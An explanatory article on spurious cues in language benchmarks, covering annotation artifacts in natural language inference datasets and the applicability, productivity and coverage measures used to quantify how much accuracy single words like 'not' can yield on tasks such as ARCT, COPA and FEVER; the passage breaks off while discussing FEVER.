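# Spurious statistical cues in language benchmarks and how they are measured

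## How a test can be passed without the skill it tests

Researchers test AI language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A spurious cue is a surface feature of a question, such as the word "not", that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test's designers intended. A model that has learned enough of these cues can pass a reasoning test while doing little reasoning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts a similar case, the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to understand human language but took its answers from its questioners' faces. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao proposed three measures for cues in text: applicability (the number of items a cue could decide), productivity (how often the cue predicts the right answer on those items) and coverage (those items as a share of the dataset).

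### Natural language inference and the basic vocabulary

Much of the research on cues concerns one task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to choose one of three labels for the pair. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it is definitely false, and "neutral" that it might be true or might not. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

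- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The example comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), in the instructions for the online crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The corpus's labels depend on a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by tying both sentences of a pair to a single photograph.

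The task is about the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors" follows from one premise and contradicts another, so a reader should not be able to infer the label from the hypothesis alone.

SNLI is a labelled dataset, meaning that each item comes with a correct answer, the label. It has a training split of 550,152 pairs, from which a model learns, a development split of 10,000 for checking progress, and a test split of 10,000 for the final score. No photo caption appears in more than one split, so a model cannot pass by remembering premises. But the same pool of workers wrote all three splits under the same instructions, so a writing habit that runs through the training split will also run through the test split, and holding items back does not protect against cues of this kind.

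The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model labels correctly. The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1/m for m equally frequent labels, or 33.3% for three. Because real datasets are rarely perfectly balanced, many papers also report the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

The simplest cues are single words, called unigrams, and pairs of neighbouring words, called bigrams. "Nobody is in a pool" contains five unigrams and four bigrams: "nobody is", "is in", "in a" and "a pool".

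### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

A model can be applied to a benchmark in two ways, which expose it to cues differently. The first language models in this literature to score close to people were fine-tuned. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in hidden words. They then added one output layer and adjusted all the network's parameters on the labelled training split of each benchmark. For MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied premises, they made three passes over about 392,000 labelled pairs, and the larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on the test split. RoBERTa, an improved BERT with more pre-training, reached 90.2%, according to the survey of earlier results in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026). Fine-tuning strengthens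 whatever lowers the error on the training split, and a word that usually appears with one label can lower it as well as an inference does.

A prompted model gets no such training on the benchmark. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested their model GPT-3 without updating its parameters. They gave it a plain-language instruction with no worked examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or typically ten to a hundred (few-shot). They tested it this way partly because of spurious cues. They warned that a fine-tuned model's score might exaggerate its real ability, and hoped that a zero-shot model would avoid spurious correlations "unless they occur very broadly" in the pre-training text.

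The line between fine-tuned and prompted models has since blurred. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes training a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 language datasets, rephrased as instructions, before testing it on types of task held out from that training. A model that is only prompted by its user may therefore have already been trained on many benchmark-style items. Prompted models have also caught up in benchmark scores. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) got 89.3% on MultiNLI by prompting the open model OLMo 3 32B, compared with 87.8% from a fine-tuned RoBERTa of the smaller size.

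### How writers leave cues behind

For SNLI, a worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs this way, an average of nearly 230 each. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used almost the same procedure for MultiNLI, with premises from ten genres, from telephone conversations to travel guides.

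In both projects, the worker knew the label before writing the sentence. Someone who has to write many false sentences soon finds a quick way to do it, and negating the premise is about the quickest. For a neutral sentence, it is easy to add a detail that the premise leaves open, such as a modifier or a purpose. For an entailed sentence, it is easy to restate the premise more vaguely.

Each item can still be correct on its own. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of SNLI, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. The problem is that, across the whole dataset, certain words occur more often with certain labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called such patterns annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and others adopted the term.

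One SNLI premise in their paper describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis has "at least three people" on the dock, with sex and exact number gone. In the neutral one she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she is "not taking money" for them. Gururangan and colleagues ranked all words by how strongly they went with each label and found the same habits across both datasets:

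| Label | Writing habit | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace the specific with the general | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, various |
| Neutral | Add a detail the premise leaves open | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Negate, or name an incompatible activity | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping |

Length was also a cue in SNLI, where the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Bigrams can predict the label better than single words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis in its data containing "nobody is" was labeled contradiction.

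Some of the wording in a dataset comes from the people who designed the task. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the dog example in SNLI's instructions contains "animals" and "outdoors", two words that tend to mark entailment, and that its neutral sentence has a purpose clause. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for wording carried over from the instructions in 14 other benchmarks, most of them for question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and about 61% of the items that workers then wrote had it too. In two of the benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer among items collected without any examples in the instructions. A common opening such as "how long" is a cue only if it tends to go with a particular answer, but the study shows how readily the wording of a few examples spreads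 through a dataset.

### What a classifier could do without the premise

To measure how much the artifacts revealed about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues ran what is now called a partial-input test, which scores a model on items missing a part that the intended solution needs. They removed the premises and trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses an unordered collection of words and bigrams, on only the hypotheses and labels.

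A classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test split correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% in genres covered by the training split and 52.3% in genres that were not, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label. The small drop suggests that the annotators' habits come from the writing task more than from the subject matter. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) also reported that models without the premise clearly beat the most frequent label on six of ten inference datasets.

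The classifier's 67% accuracy includes some lucky guesses, so fewer than two thirds of the items give away their label. If the classifier could identify the label for a share k of the items and guessed at random among the three labels on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/3. An accuracy of 0.67 gives a k of about one half, and the same calculation for MultiNLI gives about three in ten. The classifier must have drawn on many small cues, because none of the top words on the lists occurred in more than 8% of the hypotheses with its label.

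Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. They scored three strong models of the day that received both sentences. The best model labelled 93.4% of the easy SNLI items correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. The researchers concluded that models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

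The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since items without helpful wording may also be harder for a model that makes the inference. The model also scored 72.7% on items where the words of the hypothesis had misled another classifier, which is hard to explain unless it made real use of the premise. Removing the easy items doesn't solve the problem, as the paper points out, because it can create new cues. For example, removing contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

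### Who writes the items

If hurried crowd workers are the source of the artifacts, more careful writers should leave fewer. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) is an Indonesian inference dataset with test items from both lay and expert writers. The lay writers were 27 computer science students, and the experts were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years' experience in language processing. Mahendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on hypotheses alone and tested them on both groups' items. The best model scored 59.8% on the lay test set and 46.0% on the expert one. Always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 36.7% and 34.9%, so the model's advantage over that baseline fell from 23 points to 11.

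Negation shows the same difference. In the lay data, 2,319 of the 2,905 uses of "tidak" ("no" or "not") appeared in examples labeled contradiction, or 80%. In the expert data, 205 of 329 did, or 62%. That rate is still far above a third, but some of the association may be unavoidable, since negating a statement is a natural way to contradict it.

It is less clear how much of this is due to expertise. The experts also had to tag the linguistic phenomena behind each inference and spread their items over many of them. The students' instructions suggested adding "adjectives, negation words", which are two of the best-known artifacts. And since all the training items came from the students, the expert items may contain patterns of their own that the models had no chance to learn, as Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison supports the view that writers and their instructions together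 shape the cues, but it cannot separate their effects.

Language models leave stronger cues to the label in the hypotheses they write than crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions, then fine-tuned BERT on the resulting hypotheses without their premises. BERT's accuracy was between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written data. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs made with GPT-4. Checking items one at a time would not have revealed the problem, since the two researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample they checked by hand, slightly more than for SNLI.

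### What a high score is evidence for

A high score is evidence of a skill only if the score is hard to reach without it. The best model in Gururangan and colleagues' comparison scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test split, which is 53 points above chance but less than 20 points above what fastText scored without seeing any premises. Even the smaller gap may overstate how much inference the model does, because a stronger classifier can score higher from the hypotheses alone, as BERT did with 72%.

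A model that makes the inference will also get the items with helpful wording right, so the presence of cues in a dataset does not show that a given model relies on them. But prompting a model does not ensure that it ignores them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight prompted models on newly written items that none of the models could have seen. With the nouns removed, all eight kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. To interpret a score, one has to know how well a model could do on that dataset using the cues alone.

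## Applicability, productivity and coverage

Niven and Kao devised their three measures to explain a surprising score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT). *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test, whose arguments come from readers' comments on debates in the *New York Times*.

### The task

An ARCT item begins with a claim and a reason for it. Most arguments leave out the assumption that connects the two, which argumentation theorists call the warrant. "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the unstated warrant that it is bad to get wet. Each item offers two candidate warrants, and a model has to choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. The other candidate, the alternative warrant, makes the same reason support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network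 Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, use an item about Google as their example:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to use Google.
- Correct warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Alternative warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

People's ability to switch to a rival suggests that Google is not a harmful monopoly, unless every rival redirects them to Google. In that case they have no real choice, and the reason supports the opposite claim. To work this out, a reader has to know that Google is a search engine and how redirects affect consumers' choices. A reader who sees only the two warrants, that rivals do or do not redirect to Google, has no grounds for preferring either.

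Crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first, by taking a real reason and explaining how it might support the opposite of the commenter's claim. Other workers checked that the explanation was relevant. Workers then wrote the correct warrant by changing the wrong one as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. After a final check that only one warrant fitted each argument, Habernal and colleagues had 1,970 items.

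Adding or removing a "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence's meaning. In a debate about declawing cats, removing the negation from the alternative "most house cats don't face enemies" produced the correct warrant "most house cats face enemies". When the alternative had no negation, one was added to produce the correct warrant.

Habernal and colleagues split the items by the year of the debate to reduce topic overlap between splits. The training split has 1,210 items from 2011 to 2015, the validation split 316 from 2016 and the test split 444 from 2017. They also gave 173 people ten questions each from a sample of 100 test items. Participants averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and the best neural network they tried scored 56.0%.

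### The puzzle of BERT's score

*SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) then reported a public competition on the task. Twenty-one systems took part, and the winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. A year later Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the 1,210 training items, and its best run scored 77%.

Niven and Kao compared BERT's 77% with a human average of 79.8%. They attributed that average to untrained people, but it covers all 173 participants, some of whom had training. The 77% overstates BERT's typical performance, because it comes from the best of 20 runs that differed only in their random starting points. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn the task. Niven and Kao later fixed a bug in how their code set the random starting points and repeated the experiment, and the best run scored a similar 77.5%.

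Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had come so close to human performance by reasoning, because nobody had given it the background knowledge the arguments require. They looked at the items that were easy for BERT in run after run and found that it was using words in the warrants, especially "not". Habernal and colleagues had already seen signs of this in the competition. They found a negation in the correct warrant of the 32 test items that every system solved, and in the wrong warrant of the items they examined that no system solved.

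### The definitions

To measure such a cue, Niven and Kao asked how much a model would gain by using it and how often it would have the opportunity. Their definitions treat each warrant as a set of tokens, the words or parts of words into which software divides a text. Let C(i) be the set of tokens in the correct warrant of item i, W(i) the set in the wrong warrant, and n the number of items. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not, and Σ adds the results over all n items. In this slightly simplified notation, the three measures for a cue k are:

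- Applicability: α(k) = Σ 1[k is in exactly one of C(i) and W(i)]
- Productivity: π(k) = Σ 1[k is in C(i) and not in W(i)] / α(k)
- Coverage: ξ(k) = α(k) / n

A cue's applicability is the number of items in which it occurs in one warrant and not in the other. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one. Coverage is applicability divided by the total number of items.

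Applicability, productivity and coverage all describe the simple rule of choosing the warrant that contains the cue k. If both warrants contain k, or neither does, the rule cannot choose between them, so the item does not count. ARCT has items of both kinds. In one item, the warrants are "Russia has the same objectives of the US" and "Russia has the opposite objectives of the US", and neither contains "not". In another, they are "Knowing history doesn't mean that we will repeat it" and "Knowing history means that we won't repeat it", and both contain a negation.

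With two warrants, a cue with a productivity of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss. For m labels, Niven and Kao consider a cue useful if its productivity is above 1/m, the chance level.

### Ten items by hand

The following warrants are invented, and the claims and reasons are missing because the measures ignore them.

| Item | Correct warrant | Wrong warrant | "not" occurs in |
|---|---|---|---|
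| 1 | Buses are not slow | Buses are slow | correct only |
| 2 | Cats do not need claws | All cats need claws | correct only |
| 3 | Prices will not rise | Prices will rise | correct only |
| 4 | Voters will not forget | All voters will forget | correct only |
| 5 | All parks are safe | Some parks are not safe | wrong only |
| 6 | Schools will close | Not all schools will close | wrong only |
| 7 | Bans do not work and do not last | Bans do not fail | both |
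| 8 | Rain does not help | Rain does not hurt | both |
| 9 | Trains are fast | Trains are slow | neither |
| 10 | Some people agree | All people agree | neither |

The word "not" occurs in exactly one warrant in each of items 1 to 6, so its applicability is 6. The warrant with "not" is correct in items 1 to 4, so its productivity is 4/6, or 0.67. There are 10 items in total, so its coverage is 6/10, or 0.60.

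Counting warrants instead of items would make the cue look weaker. Ten of the 20 warrants contain "not", and six of those ten (60%) are correct. The figure is lower because items 7 and 8 each contribute one correct and one wrong warrant. But someone following the rule would never use it on those two items, so they should not affect an estimate of how well the rule works.

### The word "not" in ARCT

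The strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found in ARCT was "not". They calculated its productivity and coverage for each split:

| Split | Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,210 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Validation | 316 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Test | 444 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| All | 1,970 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

In the training split, "not" applied to about 800 items, and the warrant containing it was correct in roughly 520 of them, so training on this split encourages a model to prefer warrants with "not". The cue's coverage was highest in the test split, where it applied to about 342 items, but the warrant with "not" was correct in only about 178 of them. Always choosing that warrant would have done barely better than guessing on those items.

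The row for all items does not show this, because most of ARCT's items are in the training split. The overall productivity of 0.61 therefore mainly reflects the training data and is a poor guide to how useful the cue was in the test split. The two splits need separate figures because a cue has to be productive in the training split for a model to learn it, and in the test split for it to raise the model's score.

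"Not" alone therefore cannot explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao acknowledged that it was less productive in the test split, but pointed out that it was one cue among many. They found other single words that were less productive overall, mostly common ones such as "is", "do" and "are", and highly productive bigrams with "not", such as "will not" and "cannot". They gave no figures for any of these and looked at nothing longer than two words, so their cue statistics leave most of BERT's test score unexplained. They based their conclusion that cues account for the whole score on further experiments, in which BERT scored as much as 71% from the warrants alone.

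Some of the cues on their list probably overlap. English often needs "do" to form a negation, so "engines redirect" becomes "engines do not redirect". In item 2 of the invented dataset, "do" occurs only in the correct warrant, and it is there only because "not" is. A long list of productive words may therefore contain fewer separate cues than it seems to.

### Hard cases

The definitions use sets, so a word counts as present or absent however often it occurs. In item 7, the correct warrant has "not" twice and the wrong one has it once, but the cue does not apply because both contain the word. If correct warrants regularly had more negations than wrong ones, a model could learn to compare the counts, and the productivity and coverage of "not" would not show this. Measuring that pattern would require a different cue, such as "has more negations than the other warrant".

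The result also depends on what counts as a word. Niven and Kao list "cannot" as a bigram, which suggests that their software split it into "can" and "not". If so, every "cannot" also counted as a "not". Contractions can also affect the count. Niven and Kao print the correct Google warrant once with "don't" and once with "do not". If the software splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", the first version contains no "not", although both versions express the same negation.

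A word can be informative because it marks the wrong answer. In the invented dataset, "all" occurs in exactly one warrant in items 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and that warrant is correct only in item 5. Its productivity is 1/5, or 0.20, which is below the chance level of 0.5, so it is not a useful cue by Niven and Kao's condition. But choosing the warrant without "all" gives the right answer in four of the five items, which makes this rule more reliable than the one for "not". With two candidate answers, a productivity of 0.20 is therefore as informative as one of 0.80.

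Real benchmarks contain such words. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) applies the measures to COPA, a benchmark in which a model reads a premise and chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. These are the five words with the highest coverage in its 500 training items:

| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% |
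| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% |

Choosing the answer without "the" is correct in 61.2% of the applicable items, a higher rate than choosing the answer with "a" achieves. A search that kept only words with a productivity above one half would have missed both "the" and "to".

When there are more than two answers, a word that reliably marks a wrong answer is less useful than one that reliably marks the right answer. With four options, for example, it eliminates one and leaves three to choose from.

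The measures treat each cue separately, so the same item can count in favour of one cue and against another. In item 6, choosing the warrant that contains "not" gives the wrong answer, while avoiding the one that contains "all" gives the correct answer. The measures don't show which rule a model would follow when the two conflict.

The figures for several cues also cannot be added together. The coverages of "not" and "all" are 0.60 and 0.50, but together the two words apply to only seven of the ten items, because four items involve both. A rule that avoids the option containing "all" and, if that doesn't determine the answer, chooses the option containing "not" gets six of those seven right. Its productivity is therefore 0.86, higher than that of either word alone.

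BERT may have learned when to ignore the word "not" and use other cues. Niven and Kao concluded that it had, because among the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did.

In one of the competition's hardest items, a usually helpful cue points to the wrong answer. The item has the same claim and reason as the Google example, but the correct warrant is that people "can opt-out" of being indexed by the search engine, and the wrong one is that they "cannot". All the systems chose the wrong warrant. If "don't" and "cannot" both count as containing "not", the two Google items together add 2 to the word's applicability and 1 to its correct choices, the result expected from guessing at random.

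The bigram "will not" occurs only in the correct warrants of items 3 and 4, so it has an applicability of 2, a productivity of 1 and a coverage of 0.20. The word "will" alone has an applicability of 0, because whenever it occurs in the invented dataset, it is in both warrants. Its productivity is 0/0, which is undefined. A search that discarded every useless single word before combining the rest would never have tested "will not", the most productive cue considered here.

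Applicability and productivity also depend on how the words are combined. If the cue is that a warrant contains both "will" and "not" anywhere, it also applies to item 6, where the wrong warrant is "Not all schools will close". Applicability then rises to 3 and productivity falls to 0.67. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) allow for such differences in *ShortcutLens*, a visual tool for finding cues in datasets. Its patterns consist of one word, or of two words with a set number of words between them. A part of speech, such as "any verb", can replace either word.

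### Datasets with one text per item

Niven and Kao's definitions need two candidate answers to compare. Many benchmarks have only one text and a list of labels, as natural language inference does. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) adapts the measures to Czech fact-checking data, in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Here a cue applies to every claim that contains it, and coverage is the share of such claims in the dataset. Productivity is the share of them that have the most common label among them:

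π(k) = (claims with k and its most common label) / (claims with k)

In CTKFacts, whose claims come from news reports, "není" ("is not") has a productivity of 0.79 and a coverage of 0.01. The evidence usually refutes claims that contain the word, but few claims do. The word "v" ("in" or "at") is much more common, with a coverage of 0.29, but its productivity is only 0.34, so it predicts almost nothing about the label.

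This version of productivity cannot fall below 1/m on a balanced dataset with m labels, because the most common label must account for at least 1/m of the cases. A word that marks the wrong answer therefore needs no special treatment, since a word that is rare in claims of one kind must be more common in the others. However, the figure doesn't show which label the word rules out. It also requires balanced labels. If 60% of claims were true, a word with no connection to the label would still have a productivity of about 0.60. The Czech researchers dealt with this by averaging the results over ten random subsamples of the data.

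Papers do not name the measures consistently, so their figures are comparable only if the definitions match. *ShortcutLens* uses "coverage" for the raw number of items that a pattern matches, which corresponds to Niven and Kao's applicability. In *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, Derczynski, Binau and Schulte add a measure called utility, which builds on the ARCT work.

### Confidence, support, precision and recall

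Productivity is equivalent to confidence, an older measure from the analysis of shopping data. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) looked for rules such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". The confidence of this rule is the share of purchases with bread and butter that also include milk. Its support is the share of all purchases that include all three.

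This can be applied to ARCT by treating each item as a purchase. The rule's condition is that "not" occurs in exactly one warrant, and its conclusion is that this warrant is correct. Confidence is then the same as productivity. Support is coverage multiplied by productivity, because coverage includes every item that meets the condition, while support includes only those in which the conclusion also holds.

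Precision and recall, the usual measures for search engines and classifiers, relate to the pair in a similar way. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the things it should have found that it did find. A cue is like a classifier that answers only the items to which it applies. Its precision is its productivity. Since each item has one correct warrant to find, its recall is the number of correct choices divided by the number of items, which equals its support. For "not" in the ten invented items, the figures are:

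| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, confidence, precision | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| Coverage | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Support, recall | 4/10 | 0.40 |

Coverage measures how often a model could use a cue, whether or not the cue would lead it to the correct answer. Unlike recall, coverage can therefore reach 1 for a common word that carries no information. If a word occurred in exactly one warrant of every item, and was equally likely to be in the correct or the incorrect one, its coverage would be 1 and its recall 0.5.

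These equivalences hold only if one counts items rather than warrants. Treating each of the 20 warrants as a separate purchase would lower the confidence of "not" from 0.67 to 0.60, because it would include items with the word in both warrants. Rule mining and classification don't normally involve such pairs, and the way Niven and Kao handle them is their definitions' main addition to the older measures.

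In datasets with one text per item, recall usually refers to a single label, which can make a cue seem more widespread than it is. Gururangan and colleagues were measuring recall when they found that no top word occurred in more than 8% of the hypotheses with its label. Suppose a word occurs in 8% of contradictions, a third of the dataset is contradictions, and 80% of the hypotheses with the word are contradictions. Contradictions with the word then make up 8% × 1/3, or about 2.7%, of the dataset. Dividing this by 0.8 gives the share of all hypotheses with the word, so its coverage is about 3.3%, compared with a recall of 8%.

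## How much accuracy one cue can buy, and how cues are ranked

Cues often rank differently by productivity than by coverage. In the training data of FEVER, an English fact-checking benchmark, "not" appears in only 4% of claims but predicts the right label for 86% of those. The word "is" appears in 32% of claims but predicts the right label for just 38% of them. It isn't obvious from these figures which word would raise a model's score more. One way to compare them is to calculate how accurately someone could label claims using each word alone.

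### A guesser with one cue

Suppose a guesser takes the ARCT test without reading any claims or reasons. When "not" occurs in exactly one warrant, the guesser chooses that warrant, and otherwise tosses a coin.

More generally, take a cue k with coverage ξ(k) and productivity π(k), in a dataset with m equally likely answers. The guesser follows the cue on a share ξ(k) of the items and gets a share π(k) of those right. On the remaining items the guesser's accuracy is the chance level, 1/m. Overall accuracy is therefore:

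accuracy(k) = ξ(k) × π(k) + (1 − ξ(k)) / m

Subtracting the chance level gives the accuracy gain, the amount by which the cue beats blind guessing:

gain(k) = ξ(k) × π(k) + (1 − ξ(k)) / m − 1/m = ξ(k) × (π(k) − 1/m)

The expression in brackets, productivity minus the chance level, is what Derczynski and colleagues call utility, so the accuracy gain is coverage times utility.

In the ten invented items, "not" has a coverage of 0.6 and a productivity of 4/6, so its gain is 0.6 × (4/6 − 0.5), or 0.1. Counting the items directly gives the same result. The guesser gets four of the six applicable items right and, on average, two of the other four. That is six out of ten, or 0.1 above chance.

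A cue that applies to a share ξ(k) of the items can raise accuracy above chance by at most ξ(k) × (1 − 1/m), where m is the number of possible answers. With two answers, a cue that applies to a tenth of the items and is always right adds five percentage points.

Niven and Kao did not turn their figures for "not" into accuracies, but their rounded values are enough to do so:

| Split | Accuracy from following "not" | Accuracy gain in points |
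|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| Validation | 55.3% | 5.3 |
| Test | 51.5% | 1.5 |
| All | 57.0% | 7.0 |

The overall productivity of 61% for "not" is the accuracy of guessing from the cue on the 64% of items where it can be used to choose an answer. Guessing at random on the remaining items lowers the overall accuracy to 57%.

In the test split, BERT's best run got about 342 of the 444 items right, 120 more than the 222 expected by chance. Its median run, at 71.2%, was about 94 items above chance. Following the cue "not" adds about seven items over chance.

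The gain measures how much a cue improves accuracy when it is used alone and followed every time it applies. A model that has learned when to ignore "not" could gain more than seven items from it, because the model could use other words to identify exceptions among the 342 test items where the cue applies.

### Following a word or avoiding it

A ranking also has to account for words that mark the wrong answer, such as "the" and "to" in COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), the benchmark on causes and effects. In one COPA item, the premise is "The man broke his toe", and the candidate causes are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot".

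With two answers, avoiding a word has a productivity of 1 − π(k), so the gain is ξ(k) × (1/2 − π(k)), the same amount as before with the sign reversed. The percentages that *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* gives for the five words with the highest coverage can be converted back into items, and from there into gains:

| Word | In the correct answer only | In the wrong answer only | Better rule | Accuracy gain in points |
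|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 33 | 52 | avoid | 1.9 |
| a | 61 | 45 | follow | 1.6 |
| to | 33 | 49 | avoid | 1.6 |
| was | 34 | 21 | follow | 1.3 |
| in | 26 | 21 | follow | 0.5 |

The paper's main example of a cue is "a". The better rule for "a" gets eight more items right than coin tosses would, and so does the better rule for "to". Avoiding "the" gains slightly more than either, although "the" applies to fewer items than "a".

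The five gains are small and would total 6.9 points if no two of the words applied to the same item, which is unlikely for words this common. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the answers without their premises, averaged 59.6%, or 9.6 points above chance, so it must also have used other words, combinations of words, or differences in how plausible the answers sound on their own.

### Three or more answer options

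With more than two options, it is no longer clear when a cue applies. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) counts only the items where the word occurs in exactly one option. The gain from choosing that option is then ξ(k) × (π(k) − 1/4) for four options and ξ(k) × (π(k) − 1/5) for five.

Avoiding a word is now worth much less. With four options, a word that always marks a wrong answer raises the accuracy on its items only from 1/4 to 1/3, while one that always marks the right answer raises it to 1. For m options, the gain from avoiding a word is:

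gain from avoiding k = ξ(k) × (1/m − π(k)) / (m − 1)

The divisor is 1 with two options, so following and avoiding a cue are equally valuable, but it is 3 with four options. Branco and colleagues applied their definition to ARC, a set of mostly four-option school science questions. The word "water" has a coverage of 0.09 and a productivity of 0.15, ten points below chance. Avoiding it gains only 0.3 points of accuracy. The word "and" has a lower coverage, 0.06, but its productivity is 0.41, so following it gains 1.0 point. The most widespread word in their table, "to", has a coverage of 0.13 and a productivity of 0.26, for a gain of 0.1 points.

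The definition also ignores items where two or three of the four options contain the word, although the word can still narrow the choice there. Suppose "not" occurs in two of the four options and the correct answer is one of those two 70% of the time. Choosing between them at random is right 35% of the time, ten points better than chance. To include such items, let n(j) be the number of items where exactly j options contain the word, and c(j) the number of those where the correct option contains it. A guesser who chooses at random among the options with the word gains:

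gain(k) = (1/n) × Σ (c(j)/j − n(j)/m), summed over j from 1 to m − 1

With two options, only j = 1 remains and the formula reduces to the original one. Branco and colleagues published figures only for words that appear in a single option, so their table may understate what common words such as "the" could contribute.

The largest gain from one word in any of these datasets is in Commonsense Explanation, a three-option test that gives a model a nonsensical statement and asks why it makes no sense. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*. For "He drinks apple", the correct explanation is "Apple can not be drunk". Negation is a natural way to say that something is impossible, and in the training split "not" has a productivity of 72% and a coverage of 47%. Following this cue raises accuracy by 18.2 points, to 51.5%. In the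 development split, productivity is 59% and coverage is 40%, so the cue raises accuracy by 10.3 points, to 43.6%. These gains are less certain than the others, because Kavumba and colleagues give the two-answer definition and don't explain how they counted items with "not" in two of the three options.

Branco and colleagues concluded that single words and bigrams were too weak to explain how well models did on incomplete items. In PIQA, one of their four benchmarks, a model must choose which of two solutions would achieve an everyday practical goal. RoBERTa scored 73.5% when it was given the solutions without the goal, 23.5 points above chance. Among the ten or so most widespread words in PIQA, the best single rule is to avoid "the", which has a coverage of 0.05 and a productivity of 0.40, and this rule gives an accuracy only half a point above chance. They marked only words with a productivity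 above 0.5 as useful, which excludes "the", even though it gains more than twice as much accuracy as any word they did mark.

### One text and several labels

FEVER has no competing answers to compare. About 50 annotators wrote claims from sentences in Wikipedia and then altered them, for example by negating them or replacing a part. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not".

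Derczynski and colleagues therefore adapted the measures to single texts, and the Czech fact-checking researchers later used this version. It requires labels to be equally frequent, which they are not in FEVER. The training split has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 that the evidence doesn't settle, so 55% of its claims are supported.

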